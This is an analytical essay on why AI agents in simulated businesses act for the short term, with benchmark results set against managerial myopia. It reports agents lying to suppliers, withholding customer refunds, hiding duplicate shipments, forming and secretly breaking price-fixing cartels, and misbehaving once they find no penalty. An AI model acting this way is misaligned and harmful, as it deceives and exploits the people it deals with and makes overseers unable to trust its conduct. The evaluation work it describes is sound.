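# Why AI agents given long-horizon goals act for the short term, and how they compare with company managers

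## What short-horizon behavior is and how it is tested

An AI agent is a language model that acts repeatedly through software tools, with little or no human input, toward a goal someone has set. Since 2025, researchers have tested agents by putting them in charge of small simulated businesses for months of simulated time. In some of these tests, agents have taken a small immediate gain and put at risk trust, customers or investment that could have brought larger gains later. Economists have long studied a similar failing called managerial myopia, in which company managers sacrifice long-term value to improve near-term results. To compare the two, we first need to know when an agent's behavior really is short-sighted.

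Andon Labs, which tests AI models by having them run businesses, built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent operates a vending machine. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had promised a customer named Bonnie a $3.50 refund but had not sent it. Petersson (2026), in the talk *Vending-Bench*, showed the model's written reasoning. The model first planned to tell her that the payment had gone through, but rejected this as dishonest. It then considered not answering. Next it decided to pay, because handling more emails from her would take time worth more than $3.50, but it reversed itself again. "The risk of bad reviews or escalation is real", it wrote, but so was the time needed to make a payment, and it turned to finding cheaper suppliers. The business magazine Inc. reported that the agent did not pay the refund.

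The agent appears to have kept $3.50 and lost a customer. Whether that was a mistake depends on how much Bonnie would have spent later, how many weeks were left, and whether unhappy customers in this simulation can stay away.

### How an agent works

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the paper that introduced the test, describes the simplest kind of agent as a loop. The model reads its goal and a list of tools, then writes a command, such as one to email a wholesaler. A program carries out the command and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model writes its next command. In the current version, a simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages (Andon Labs, *Vending-Bench 2*).

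A harness is the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and prompts. The same model can do well in one harness and badly in another. In *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, the founders of Andon Labs say they gave every model the same plain harness so that the scores would reflect the models. They concede that even a plain harness may suit some models better than others.

A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. In the first Vending-Bench, the harness gave the model only the latest 30,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while most runs used around 25 million. Once a promise to a customer was no longer in those latest tokens, the agent could take it into account only if it had saved it in one of the available databases and looked it up.

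Reinforcement learning is one of the methods developers use to train such models before deploying them. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is called the reward, and an episode is one complete attempt, from the start to the final reward. A simulated year of vending is structured like an episode, but it tests the model rather than training it. The model does not change during the year, so whatever it does about refunds comes from its earlier training or from what it reads during the simulation.

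A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a dollar one step away counts as 90 cents, and a dollar ten steps away as 35 cents. Developers can set the discount factor in a training procedure, but nobody can read it directly from an agent at work. An observer has to infer from the agent's choices how steeply it discounts, if at all.

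### The definition, and a $3 refund

An agent shows short-horizon behavior when it chooses an action that brings a higher near-term return but lowers the total return. The horizon of a choice is how far ahead consequences still affect it. Returns are judged by the objective the agent's operator set, even if other people would prefer a different one, and by what the agent could have expected at the time. For example, suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 can go out of business without warning, so losing a sensible order that way is bad luck and doesn't show short-horizon behavior.

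Suppose a customer whose purchases bring in $0.50 a week asks for a $3 refund and will leave if refused. Refusing saves $3 today but loses $3 over the next six weeks, so it pays only if fewer than six weeks of future purchases count. With 40 weeks left, an agent that refuses gives up $20 to save $3.

If the business has no end date, the better choice depends on the weekly discount factor, δ. If the first lost purchase is one week away, the lost purchases are worth 0.50 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which adds up to 0.50 × δ/(1 − δ). This equals $3 when δ/(1 − δ) = 6, so δ = 6/7, or about 0.86. The agent gains by paying if δ is higher than this and by refusing if it is lower.

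A weekly discount factor of 0.86 implies extreme impatience. It makes a dollar ten weeks away worth 21 cents today, and a dollar a year away worth a small fraction of a cent. A firm that discounted the future at 10 percent a year would use a weekly factor of about 0.998, so no ordinary cost of capital could justify turning this customer down.

The general condition has the same form. Let g be the gain now, L(t) the loss to be expected t periods later, and T the number of periods that count. Taking the gain is right only if

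g > δ·L(1) + δ²·L(2) + … + δᵀ·L(T)

The losses L(t) are expected losses, so they depend on how likely a refusal is to lose the customer. The example assumed this was certain. If the chance is only 10 percent, the expected loss falls to five cents a week, and refusing is the better choice unless more than 60 weeks remain, which is longer than the Vending-Bench year. With 40 weeks left, refusing is a mistake only if the chance is above 15 percent.

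An agent has a short horizon if it counts too few weeks or discounts later weeks too steeply. An agent that counts all 40 weeks will refuse the same refund as a short-horizon agent if it wrongly believes that customers never leave.

### What resembles it

Many failures in these simulations are due to incompetence, where the agent pursues the long-run result but doesn't achieve it. In the shortest run that Backlund and Petersson report for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, the agent believed its orders had arrived before they had, so it could not stock the vending machine. It decided that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the $2 daily fee kept leaving its account, it tried to contact the FBI. The agent was not trading later money for earlier money, since it earned nothing in either the short or the long run.

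Newer models can still be weak managers. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a test in which one agent runs 20 vending machines from a shared warehouse, and four of the five agents tested did worse than a rule-based inventory control method. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 over the year covered by Vending-Bench 2. The best model as of September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged $15,515. A low final balance is poor evidence of a short horizon because bad buying and pricing can also explain it.

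Dishonesty is also distinct from short-horizon behavior, because a lie can benefit an agent over any horizon. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00. The new supplier matched the invented price. If the supplier never finds out, the agent can save money on repeated orders with no later penalty. Some misconduct even involves long-term planning. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a rival into a dependent customer so that it could dictate his prices.

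Lies and incompetence can also be hard to tell apart, because models often misremember prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window when the model wrote it, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. A similar rule would be useful in tests of short-horizon behavior. An agent that has lost all record of a customer cannot weigh her future business, so its refusal is weak evidence of how much it values the future.

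An agent may also act for the short term because it correctly believes the task ends soon. Under the Vending-Bench 2 instructions, the agent has one year, and only its bank balance at the end counts. Unrealized profits don't count, and neither does any remaining customer goodwill. Using the numbers in the refund example, an agent with this objective should pay refunds in the first week and refuse them in the last five weeks. Many people would object to cheating customers at the end of the year, but their objection would be to the agent's dishonesty or its objective, not to its foresight.

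AI researchers also use the word "horizon" in another sense. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task the model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This shows how long a job a model can finish, not how much weight it gives next month's consequences when it makes a choice today. Early agents on Vending-Bench often broke down partway, but by 2026 models got through the full year all the time, Axel Backlund told Latent Space. An agent that keeps a shop going for 365 days may still decide each refund as if its later effects did not matter.

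### Three tests

A single refusal, then, fits several explanations. Three questions help to narrow them down.

Whether keeping Bonnie's $3.50 counts as short-horizon behavior depends on whether the simulation penalizes it later. In the first Vending-Bench, a formula calculates each day's sales from a base figure for each product, adjusted for price, day of the week, month, weather and the variety on offer, plus random noise. It does not include how the agent treated earlier customers. For Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs added unhappy customers who demand refunds, and it gives day, season, weather and price as examples of what drives sales. None of these examples represents reputation (what others expect of the agent from its past conduct, and the income that depends on it), though reputation may still have an effect. If it has none, Bonnie's anger could lead to more emails but no lost sales,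 and keeping the $3.50 probably raised the final balance. By the definition above, that would not be short-horizon behavior. It would still be a worrying sign for a real shop, since the agent wrote that the risk of bad reviews was real and kept the money anyway.

To tell whether a choice lowered the final result, a tester needs to know what would have happened otherwise. Comparing different models doesn't show this. Claude Opus 5.5, which refuses refunds, averaged $9,235 against $14,428 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, but the two models may also differ in how well they buy, price and restock. Comparing single runs of one model doesn't show it either, because the results vary too much. The average for Claude Opus 5 has a spread of about $2,100 either way, which is too large for the effect of a refund of a few dollars to be detectable.

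A tester could instead compare whole policies, such as paying every refund and paying none, over many runs. Or the tester could replay one decision from the same starting point. Petersson describes how Andon Labs does this by copying a real business, along with the agent's history, and letting the copy continue in simulation. The company used this method to give a radio-station agent the same listener's request 25 times with each of four models. A tester could use it to simulate the rest of the year after the agent pays a refund and after it refuses.

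The test should compare final balances rather than the number of customers kept, because the agent can put early cash to use. It starts with $500 and can buy stock with whatever it saves. The run ends if it fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row, so an agent close to that limit has a good reason to hold on to $3.

Another test is to change only the horizon, telling the agent that it has four weeks, or 40, or no end date. In the refund example, an agent that does not discount should start paying the refund once more than six weeks remain. An agent with a weekly discount factor of 0.9 should start at 11 weeks. With a factor of 0.8 the agent should never pay, because even endless business from this customer is worth only $2 to it. The point at which an agent switches is therefore evidence of how it weighs the future, provided that it believes customers leave when they are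 refused. If it refuses at every length, the cause may be steep discounting, a fixed habit or a belief that refusals cost nothing. To tell these apart, the tester also has to vary the size of the later loss.

Reading an agent's written reasoning can help with all of this but can't replace it. In one run, Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". That reason for withholding money has nothing to do with time, but the result would look the same as impatience to an outside observer.

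AI agents may act for the short term because the task has a fixed end date, they were trained on short episodes, their rewards measure early results instead of the final one, they choose one step at a time without a plan, or their context window is too small to hold the results of earlier choices. Some of these causes have close parallels in companies, where managers also work toward reporting dates and their pay often depends on early measures.

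## How agents treat customers, suppliers and rivals over a simulated year

Most of the evidence on how agents treat customers, suppliers and rivals comes from Vending-Bench 2 and its competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena. In both, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It finds wholesalers online and orders from them by email, sets prices, moves goods from storage to the machine, and deals with customers who write to demand refunds.

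Andon Labs has published the agent's instructions. The model plays Charles Paxton, an AI agent at the company Vendings and Stuff, which will give it no further help. Its main task for the year is to "maximize profits and your bank account balance", and the company will judge it "solely on your bank account balance at the end of one year". An earlier line also mentions managing the machine "effectively", but "solely" leaves little room for any criterion except money.

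Some suppliers are dishonest too, and quote unreasonable prices or supply something other than what they offered. Andon Labs designed even the honest ones to get as much as they can out of a customer. An agent that bluffs in a negotiation may therefore be dealing with a supplier that is trying to cheat it.

In the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news site, the agents in the July 2026 games knew their rivals were AI but not which models they were, because they all used human pseudonyms. An agent can also report a rival to the management. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), every report got the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", and no action followed.

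### Customers

Opus 4.6 avoided paying other refunds besides Bonnie's $3.50. In its year-end review, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" as a winning strategy and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars, according to the website Claude World. Its successor, Opus 4.7, also denied refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026).

Claude Opus 5 went furthest in avoiding payments to customers. Over six Arena games it paid them a total of $8.54, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, TechRepublic reported. In one run, Opus 5 saw no clear penalty for ignoring refund emails and reasoned that doing so would save money and tokens.

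Refunds were a small part of the business, whether agents paid them or not. TechFeed puts GPT-5.6 Sol's final balance in the July games at about $7,400, so its refunds came to roughly 1.5 percent of that. Andon Labs estimates that refusing refunds gains an agent at most about $424 a run, less than 4 percent of the $11,182 that Opus 5 averaged when it ran a machine alone.

Opus 5's total of only $8.54 in refunds suggests that it followed a rule instead of weighing each request. An agent that cared about sales over the whole year and expected refused customers to leave would pay refunds in the early months and stop near the end. Opus 5 paid almost nothing at any point in the year, so either it gave later sales very little weight or it believed that it would lose no sales by refusing. Its remark about the missing penalty makes the second explanation more likely, though the remark comes from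 a single run.

This behavior has continued in later models. In the runs Andon Labs published in September 2026, Opus 5.5 refused refunds, and Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's AI company, refused most of them.

### Suppliers

Agents lie to suppliers mainly to get lower prices. Opus 4.6 told one wholesaler that it was "a loyal customer ordering 500+ units monthly exclusively from you". But it had also bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order with that wholesaler. The lie got it a 40 percent price cut, Claude World reported.

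*Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana* (Miranda, 2026) describes an email in which Opus 5 told a supplier that an order had arrived with the wrong items. Opus 5 said it had opened the box itself to check, which a language model cannot do, and used this false claim to demand, and get, 72 free units.

All three models that Andon Labs tested in September lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 quoted a new supplier prices about 21% below what it had really paid its previous distributor, and said the distributor had charged those prices for months. It had worked with that distributor for about three weeks. Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler whose price was $2.55 to match $2.45, and two steps later told another supplier that the wholesaler was charging $2.45. It also wrote into its notes, as a policy, that it would hide duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen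 lie to a supplier. It also kept goods it hadn't been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

False quotes like these aren't necessarily short-sighted, since they can save the agent money on every order. Hiding a duplicate shipment is closer to short-term behavior, because the agent gains once and could lose a good source of stock for months if the supplier finds out.

### Rivals

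Rivals in the Arena can respond to how an agent treats them, because each one is another AI agent with its own email and notes. Much of what the agents wrote to each other was about fixing prices. Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors into a cartel. Opus 4.8 agreed to a similar deal and raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34 percent, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 4.8 often threatened rivals with a price war if they did not keep to the agreed prices.

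Models differ in how readily they collude. Andon Labs ran five Arena games between Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, and GPT-5.5 never joined one. In other business simulations that the company ran internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, chance would still produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but that explains only part of the difference.

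Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

Miranda reports that Opus 5 also broke eleven agreements in total, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one game, Opus 5 promised Kimi K3 that their pact would last all year, secretly broke it 12 days later, and waited another week before admitting it. In another, it sent an email headed "Let's stop the price war" while planning to keep cutting prices on its most profitable products. These totals do not measure how reliably each model keeps its agreements, because a model that makes more agreements has more to break.

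Forming a cartel takes some regard for the future, because each member gives up sales it could win today by undercutting the others and expects higher margins later in return. A member that breaks the cartel gains those sales now but puts the later margins at risk. Suppose a cartel earns an agent $5 a day more than a price war would. Over the 300 days left in the year, that adds up to $1,500, so if undercutting would set off a price war for the rest of the year, it has to bring in more than $1,500 before the rival notices. To tell whether Opus 5 lost money by breaking its agreements, one would need its daily profits before and after each break, and an estimate of what it would have earned by keeping them. Customers would have gained in any case, because they pay for a cartel's extra profit through higher prices.

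### Conduct and the final balance

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the best score, and according to Andon Labs it never lied. Results in February had suggested that ruthlessness was profitable. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6, which behaved ruthlessly, averaged just over $8,000 when running a vending machine alone, against just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

| Model | Average final balance, running alone | Reported conduct |
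|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Lied to suppliers, paid almost no refunds, formed and broke cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lied to suppliers, denied refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds, did not collude |
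| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Paid refunds, reported Opus 5's price deals, broke two truces |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers, avoided refunds, organized a cartel |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted true prices, never joined a cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Outside the top ten in September | No deception found, joined some cartels |

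The table shows little association between conduct and balances, and it could show only a rough one because the balances come from solo runs and some of the conduct comes from the Arena. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 have the cleanest records on lying and collusion, but their balances are almost at opposite ends of the range.

Among the Claude models, better conduct has sometimes gone with lower earnings, but there is little reason to think that one caused the other. Opus 5.5 gave up cartels and earned less than Opus 5. However, a solo run has no rivals to form a cartel with, so this restraint cannot have lowered its solo score.

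Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 but made less money, and Andon Labs describes several reasons for its poor results. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty. It also paid suppliers about twice the price that Opus 4.7 negotiated. Honesty may partly explain that difference, since Opus 4.7 lied in negotiations, but GPT-6 Astra earned more than either of them without lying. Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8 and finished behind it in the Arena.

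The ranking also changes when models compete. Opus 4.7 earned more than GPT-5.5 when each ran alone, and Opus 5 earned more than GPT-5.6 Sol, but in both cases the OpenAI model won in the Arena. The July result was close, at about $7,400 to $7,000. The September games are evidence against the idea that honesty is more profitable when rivals can respond, because GPT-6 Sol won three of the four while lying to suppliers. It averaged $10,530, against $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. OpenAI's models may just be better at pricing against competitors.

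All of these averages come from only five or six runs for each model alone, or four to six games in the Arena. The $245 gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 is too small to show which does better, because Andon Labs gives margins of $2,094 and $1,181 around their averages. GPT-6 Astra's lead of more than $4,300 over Opus 5 is much less likely to be due to luck.

The effect of a refund policy is far too small to detect in so few runs. If the $2,094 for Opus 5 is the standard deviation across runs, as similar figures were in the first Vending-Bench paper, a tester would need about 380 runs in which the agent pays refunds and 380 in which it refuses them to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a $424 difference. A simulated year costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so the experiment would cost roughly $80,000 to $600,000 for models that vary as much as Opus 5.

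A few runs are enough to prove that a model sometimes lies, but they are weaker evidence that it never does, because a model that lies in one run out of three still has about a 9 percent chance of getting through six runs without a lie. Andon Labs also chooses which excerpts to publish and sells a platform for AI-run companies, so it has a commercial interest in how people see such agents. The scores predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in November 2026.

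### Whether bad conduct lowers later sales

Andon Labs' published descriptions do not establish whether refusing a refund or lying lowers an agent's later sales in Vending-Bench 2. None of the sales factors they mention reflects how the agent has treated customers, but the list may be incomplete. Andon Labs says customers in the Arena "almost always pick the cheapest options", so loyalty can have little effect on their choices.

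It is also unclear what consequences an agent can face for lying to a supplier. Backlund and Petersson explain that in the first version, a language model wrote each supplier's reply using real information about that wholesaler and the agent's request. A supplier simulated this way might object to a false statement about its own deliveries, but it would have no obvious way to learn what the agent paid elsewhere. Andon Labs has since made suppliers tougher negotiators, but that does not mean they check what an agent tells them.

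The agents have to guess what the penalties are, and their guesses differ. Opus 4.8 turned down one cartel because colluding was "risky and probably against the rules", and at other times it considered what punishments the simulation might contain. Andon Labs concluded that fear of consequences, more than ethics, explained its restraint. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given a moral reason: "Ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion". Opus 5 looked for a penalty for ignoring refund emails and found none. If it was right, ignoring them suited the objective it had been given.

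An agent that behaves well only because it expects a penalty may behave badly once it decides there is none. This makes good conduct in a simulation hard to interpret. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.5 might both refuse to join the same cartel, but only Sonnet 4.5's stated reason would still apply if nobody were enforcing the rules.

### Real customers and other simulations

Real customers can bargain as well as complain. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a 2025 experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. But its customers, mostly Anthropic employees, bargained with it over the office chat system, and it kept giving in. It handed out discount codes, lowered prices it had already quoted and gave some items away. When an employee questioned the discounts,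 the agent announced that it would end them, but within days it was offering them again.

Giving a customer too much can be as short-sighted as refusing Bonnie $3.50. The agent pleased the customer writing to it and gave up income the shop needed later. Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree. Sonnet 3.7 was also a much weaker model than those of 2026, so dealing with real customers may not explain the whole difference.

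Customers of a real vending machine can also come back or stop coming. By August 2025, Andon Labs' seven machines had taken more than $14,000 from over 500 users, according to the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). That is roughly $28 a user. Even after the cost of the goods, a customer who would spend that much again could easily be worth more than a $3 refund.

Other simulations make relationships matter more. In CoffeeBench, six firms trade for 90 days, so a firm that cheats a trading partner may need that partner again within weeks. LH-Deception, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures trust directly. One model carries out a series of tasks for a second, which supervises it and revises its trust as the work goes on. A third then checks the full record for deception. Xu and colleagues tested 11 models and found that deception became more common under pressure and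 reduced the supervisor's trust. That trust is a form of reputation, so deception here carries a delayed penalty. It would count as short-horizon behavior only if it also left the agent worse off by the end of the task.

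## How agents handle investment and delayed costs

Unlike Vending-Bench 2, some simulations have published rules for how treating customers badly lowers later sales. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) describes one in which an agent runs a fictional software company, NovaMind, for 500 days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the company's cash on the last day. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

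### How NovaMind gains and loses customers

The agent can take any number of steps in each simulated week. It writes Python code to search the company's records and to set prices, advertising, customer support, computing capacity and product development. Customers belong to 26 groups with different needs. Each customer subscribes if the product's quality exceeds a hidden minimum, which depends on the price, and decides again at each monthly billing date.

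Several of the agent's choices trade money now against money later. Advertisements inside the product earn revenue every day but make the product worse for customers. Cutting support saves money at once, but unresolved complaints pile up and damage customers' relationship with the company. With research, the agent pays when a project starts, but the product improves only when the project finishes, days or weeks later. Both the delay and the size of the improvement are random. Rivals also catch up with part of any general improvement, typically 20 to 50 percent of it at a time, but improvements aimed at a single customer group are harder to copy.

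Customers' satisfaction raises or lowers the company's reputation a little each day, and an angry customer who cancels does extra damage. Reputation in turn affects how many new people arrive. The expected number of prospective customers in group g on day t is

λ(g,t) = R × D × C × M × A × Z × [Σ x(c)·L(c)/x₀ + Σ N(h)·W(h,g)]

R is the company's reputation in the group and D is the share of the market still available. C is the season, M is the state of the economy, A is the public's reaction to the company's social media posts, and Z is temporary surges in demand. The first sum in the brackets is the number of people brought in by advertising. The agent spends x(c) on each channel c, and every x₀ dollars bring in L(c) people. The second sum is the number brought in by word of mouth, where each of the N(h) subscribers in group h brings in W(h,g) people from group g.

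Reputation multiplies the combined number of people brought in by advertising and word of mouth, so losing it makes both less productive. If advertising would bring 20 people a day and word of mouth 30, a one-fifth drop in reputation means 40 people arrive instead of 50, for the same advertising bill. The ten who stay away would have recommended the product to others, so the loss grows for as long as reputation stays low.

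### Results

Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times with the same random seed, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished above $1 million in their best run. The study did not test the later models Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Final cash in best run | Bankrupt runs out of three |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based policy | $15,756,408 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12,630,078 | 1 |
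| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11,313,982 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,399,209 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,346 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,126 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $70,620 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,260 | 2 |

These figures come from the latest version of the paper. In June 2026, Chen and colleagues' project page still listed GPT-5.5 among the models that finished above $1 million. They also noted that Opus 4.8 had handled some requests that Fable 5 refused, so the early Fable 5 runs were partly Opus 4.8's work.

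The rule-based policy is a short program with no language model. It keeps its prices fixed and serves one customer group, spending $6,000 a day on development for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising. It stops this spending only if cash falls to $100,000. It beat every agent without forecasting anything. However, Chen and colleagues picked it as the best of 24 versions they had tried on the same random seed, and its code already specifies the most effective advertising channel, which agents have to find out. Its success still shows that steady investment in one customer group is very profitable in this simulation.

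Investment makes a company look worse at first. In Fable 5's best run, the most profitable of any model, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 and then grew twentyfold. An agent that judged the strategy by its bank balance after a month would have abandoned it.

The three models that played cautiously and never went bankrupt, Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6, all lost most of their starting money. GPT-5.6 Sol played more boldly and went bankrupt in two of its three runs, around day 190. Counting each bankruptcy as zero, it still averaged about $3.8 million per run, ten times Qwen's best result. Three runs on one seed are too few to rank the models confidently, but the gap between bold and cautious play is large.

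### Four ways of running the company

Claude Opus 4.7 is the most likely case of short-horizon behavior. In its best run, it narrowed its strategy early and repeatedly chose to spend less, wait and protect its cash, but it still lost 93 percent of the money. Cutting development raises the balance for a few weeks and lowers revenue afterwards. This fits the definition of short-horizon behavior if the development would have paid off. But the agent may already have spent badly, in which case stopping was sensible. A tester could find out by restarting the run from the day before the cuts and using the rule-based policy instead.

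Claude Opus 4.8 built a large customer base, then became passive once it had a cash reserve. Chen and colleagues describe this as a shift to harvesting, or collecting money from existing customers without investing enough to keep them. By the middle of the run, it had no customers left. It had more than twice the cash the rule-based policy starts with and about 250 days to use it, so giving up on growth looks like a costly mistake.

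Opus 4.8's analysis from day 231 helps explain the decision. About 85 percent of the roughly 16,000 customers due to renew that week cancelled, including all of the roughly 10,600 recent customers on its cheapest plan. Winning them back would have required a much better product while rivals were improving theirs. If Opus 4.8 was short-sighted, it was probably earlier, when it signed up customers faster than it improved the product. Harvesting can also be the safer choice. GPT-5.5 reached $6.58 million partway through a run, but the only run it completed ended with $33,260.

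GPT-5.6 Sol grew fastest, then let its customer base shrink to nothing by day 420. Winding down was reasonable in principle, because only final cash counts and an agent should stop paying for development some time before day 500. Day 420 seems early, since a customer who stayed could have paid two or three more monthly bills. But keeping customers also costs money for computing, support and development, so it is unclear whether the wind-down came a few weeks too soon.

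Fable 5 kept a smaller customer base until the end and was still revising its plans in the final weeks. It aimed 88 percent of its development spending at particular customer groups, where rivals were slower to catch up. Keeping customers to the end earned it little, although its strategy looks like the most far-sighted of the four. According to a script it wrote on day 469, it had $12,587,222 in cash, about $43,000 less than it finished with. In the same script, it planned to cut weekly spending on operations from $35,000 to $7,000 by the last week. Fable 5 was therefore also winding down, though more gradually than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the causes of its success came much earlier.

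### Forecasts and the 50-day version

An agent can neglect the future because it gives later money little weight or because it cannot predict the results of its actions. Each week, Chen and colleagues asked the agents to predict how much cash they would have four weeks later. Over the first four weeks, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, all of which went bankrupt in every run. These weaker models also put less than 20 percent of their advertising money into the best channel, which is worse than choosing at random. Both results suggest that they did not understand the business, and an agent like that would fail however much weight it gave to later money.

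The forecasts are less informative about the stronger models. Four weeks is too short to capture most of the effects of research or reputation, and forecasting is easy for an agent that plans to spend nothing.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the agents. No model finished above its starting cash. Impatience should do little harm over such a short period, because there is little future to neglect. These results therefore suggest that the agents also managed poorly.

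The 50-day result would be stronger evidence if it were clear that a company could make a profit in that time. Customers pay monthly, so a company that starts with no customers can collect only one or two payments from each one it gains. The best strategy may be to spend almost nothing and finish slightly below $1 million. In that case, an agent that invested heavily was planning too far beyond the 50 days. Running the rule-based policy and a policy of doing nothing for 50 days would provide a fair standard for judging the agents.

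A test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 also suggests that delay is only part of the difficulty. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitors, the task became much easier, even though research and reputation took just as long to bring benefits. The main results came from a plain harness that clears the agent's history every week and keeps only a memory file. Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code than in this harness, as did GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Both models took fewer steps per simulated day in the commercial harnesses, so some of the apparent neglect of the future may be a habit of finishing quickly.

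### An online shop with late refunds and reviews

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an online shop to run for 365 days, using product and demand data from 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace. The agent chooses up to 50 products to list and pays the supplier only when a customer orders. The customer's money arrives after delivery, and so do most refunds and bad reviews. A product can therefore sell well for days before the agent learns that the product is losing money.

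Unlike in Vending-Bench 2, the instructions explain how a bad reputation reduces traffic. A new shop starts with a rating of 4.0. It gets normal traffic or better at 3.8 or above, 80 percent of normal between 3.3 and 3.8, and only 10 percent below 2.5. The starting rating counts as 20 orders, and a bad review counts as two orders rated 1. If the shop's first order gets a bad review, the rating falls to (20 × 4 + 2 × 1)/22, or 3.73, and traffic drops by a fifth. But the damage is easy to repair, because a normal order counts as 4.5 and three of them bring the rating back above 3.8.

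Some agents gave up profit on each sale to protect their rating and get more traffic later, which is the opposite of short-horizon behavior. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol lowered prices on reliable products so that more trouble-free orders would raise its score. Qwen3.7-Max repriced 40 products after an early bad review. In the vending simulation, by contrast, Opus 5 refused refunds after looking for a penalty and finding none. The comparison suggests that agents respond to delayed costs when told what those costs are, although the models and tasks both differ.

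Other agents were slow to learn from delayed results. Qwen3.7-Plus kept a risky product on sale to observe it longer, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro left its listings unchanged after refunds.

Shi and colleagues tested eight models in two harnesses, running each of the 16 combinations three times. The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max in the Hermes harness, finished with an average of 59,460 yuan. Three people with no e-commerce experience averaged 217,610 yuan, so the best combination reached 27.3 percent of the human average. A simple rule-based program that replaced products that had stopped selling beat six of the 16 combinations.

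The human shops made more money because they sold more, with 9,442 orders to Qwen3.7-Max's 1,929. They also moved to more expensive products as their cash grew, while several models stayed with the cheap goods they had started with. Neglect of refunds and reviews does not explain the gap. The human shops' average rating of 3.98 was close to Qwen's 3.90, and something went wrong with 12.5 percent of their orders, compared with 15.7 percent of Qwen's. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the humans on both measures and still made far less money.

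Many agents became less active over the year, and some let their range of products shrink. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 went from 47 listings on day 54 to three on day 322. It removed weak products on the assumption that their traffic would move to the remaining ones, but each product in this simulation has its own demand. By the definition used here, this was a mistake rather than short-horizon behavior, because the agent gave up immediate sales to pursue a later gain that was impossible.

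Failing to add new products is harder to judge. A new listing starts with a fifth of normal exposure, reaches full exposure after 14 days, and then slowly loses it. Replacing old products is therefore an investment, but it requires no cash up front. An agent that stops replacing them saves only effort, so a preference for early money cannot explain why it stops.

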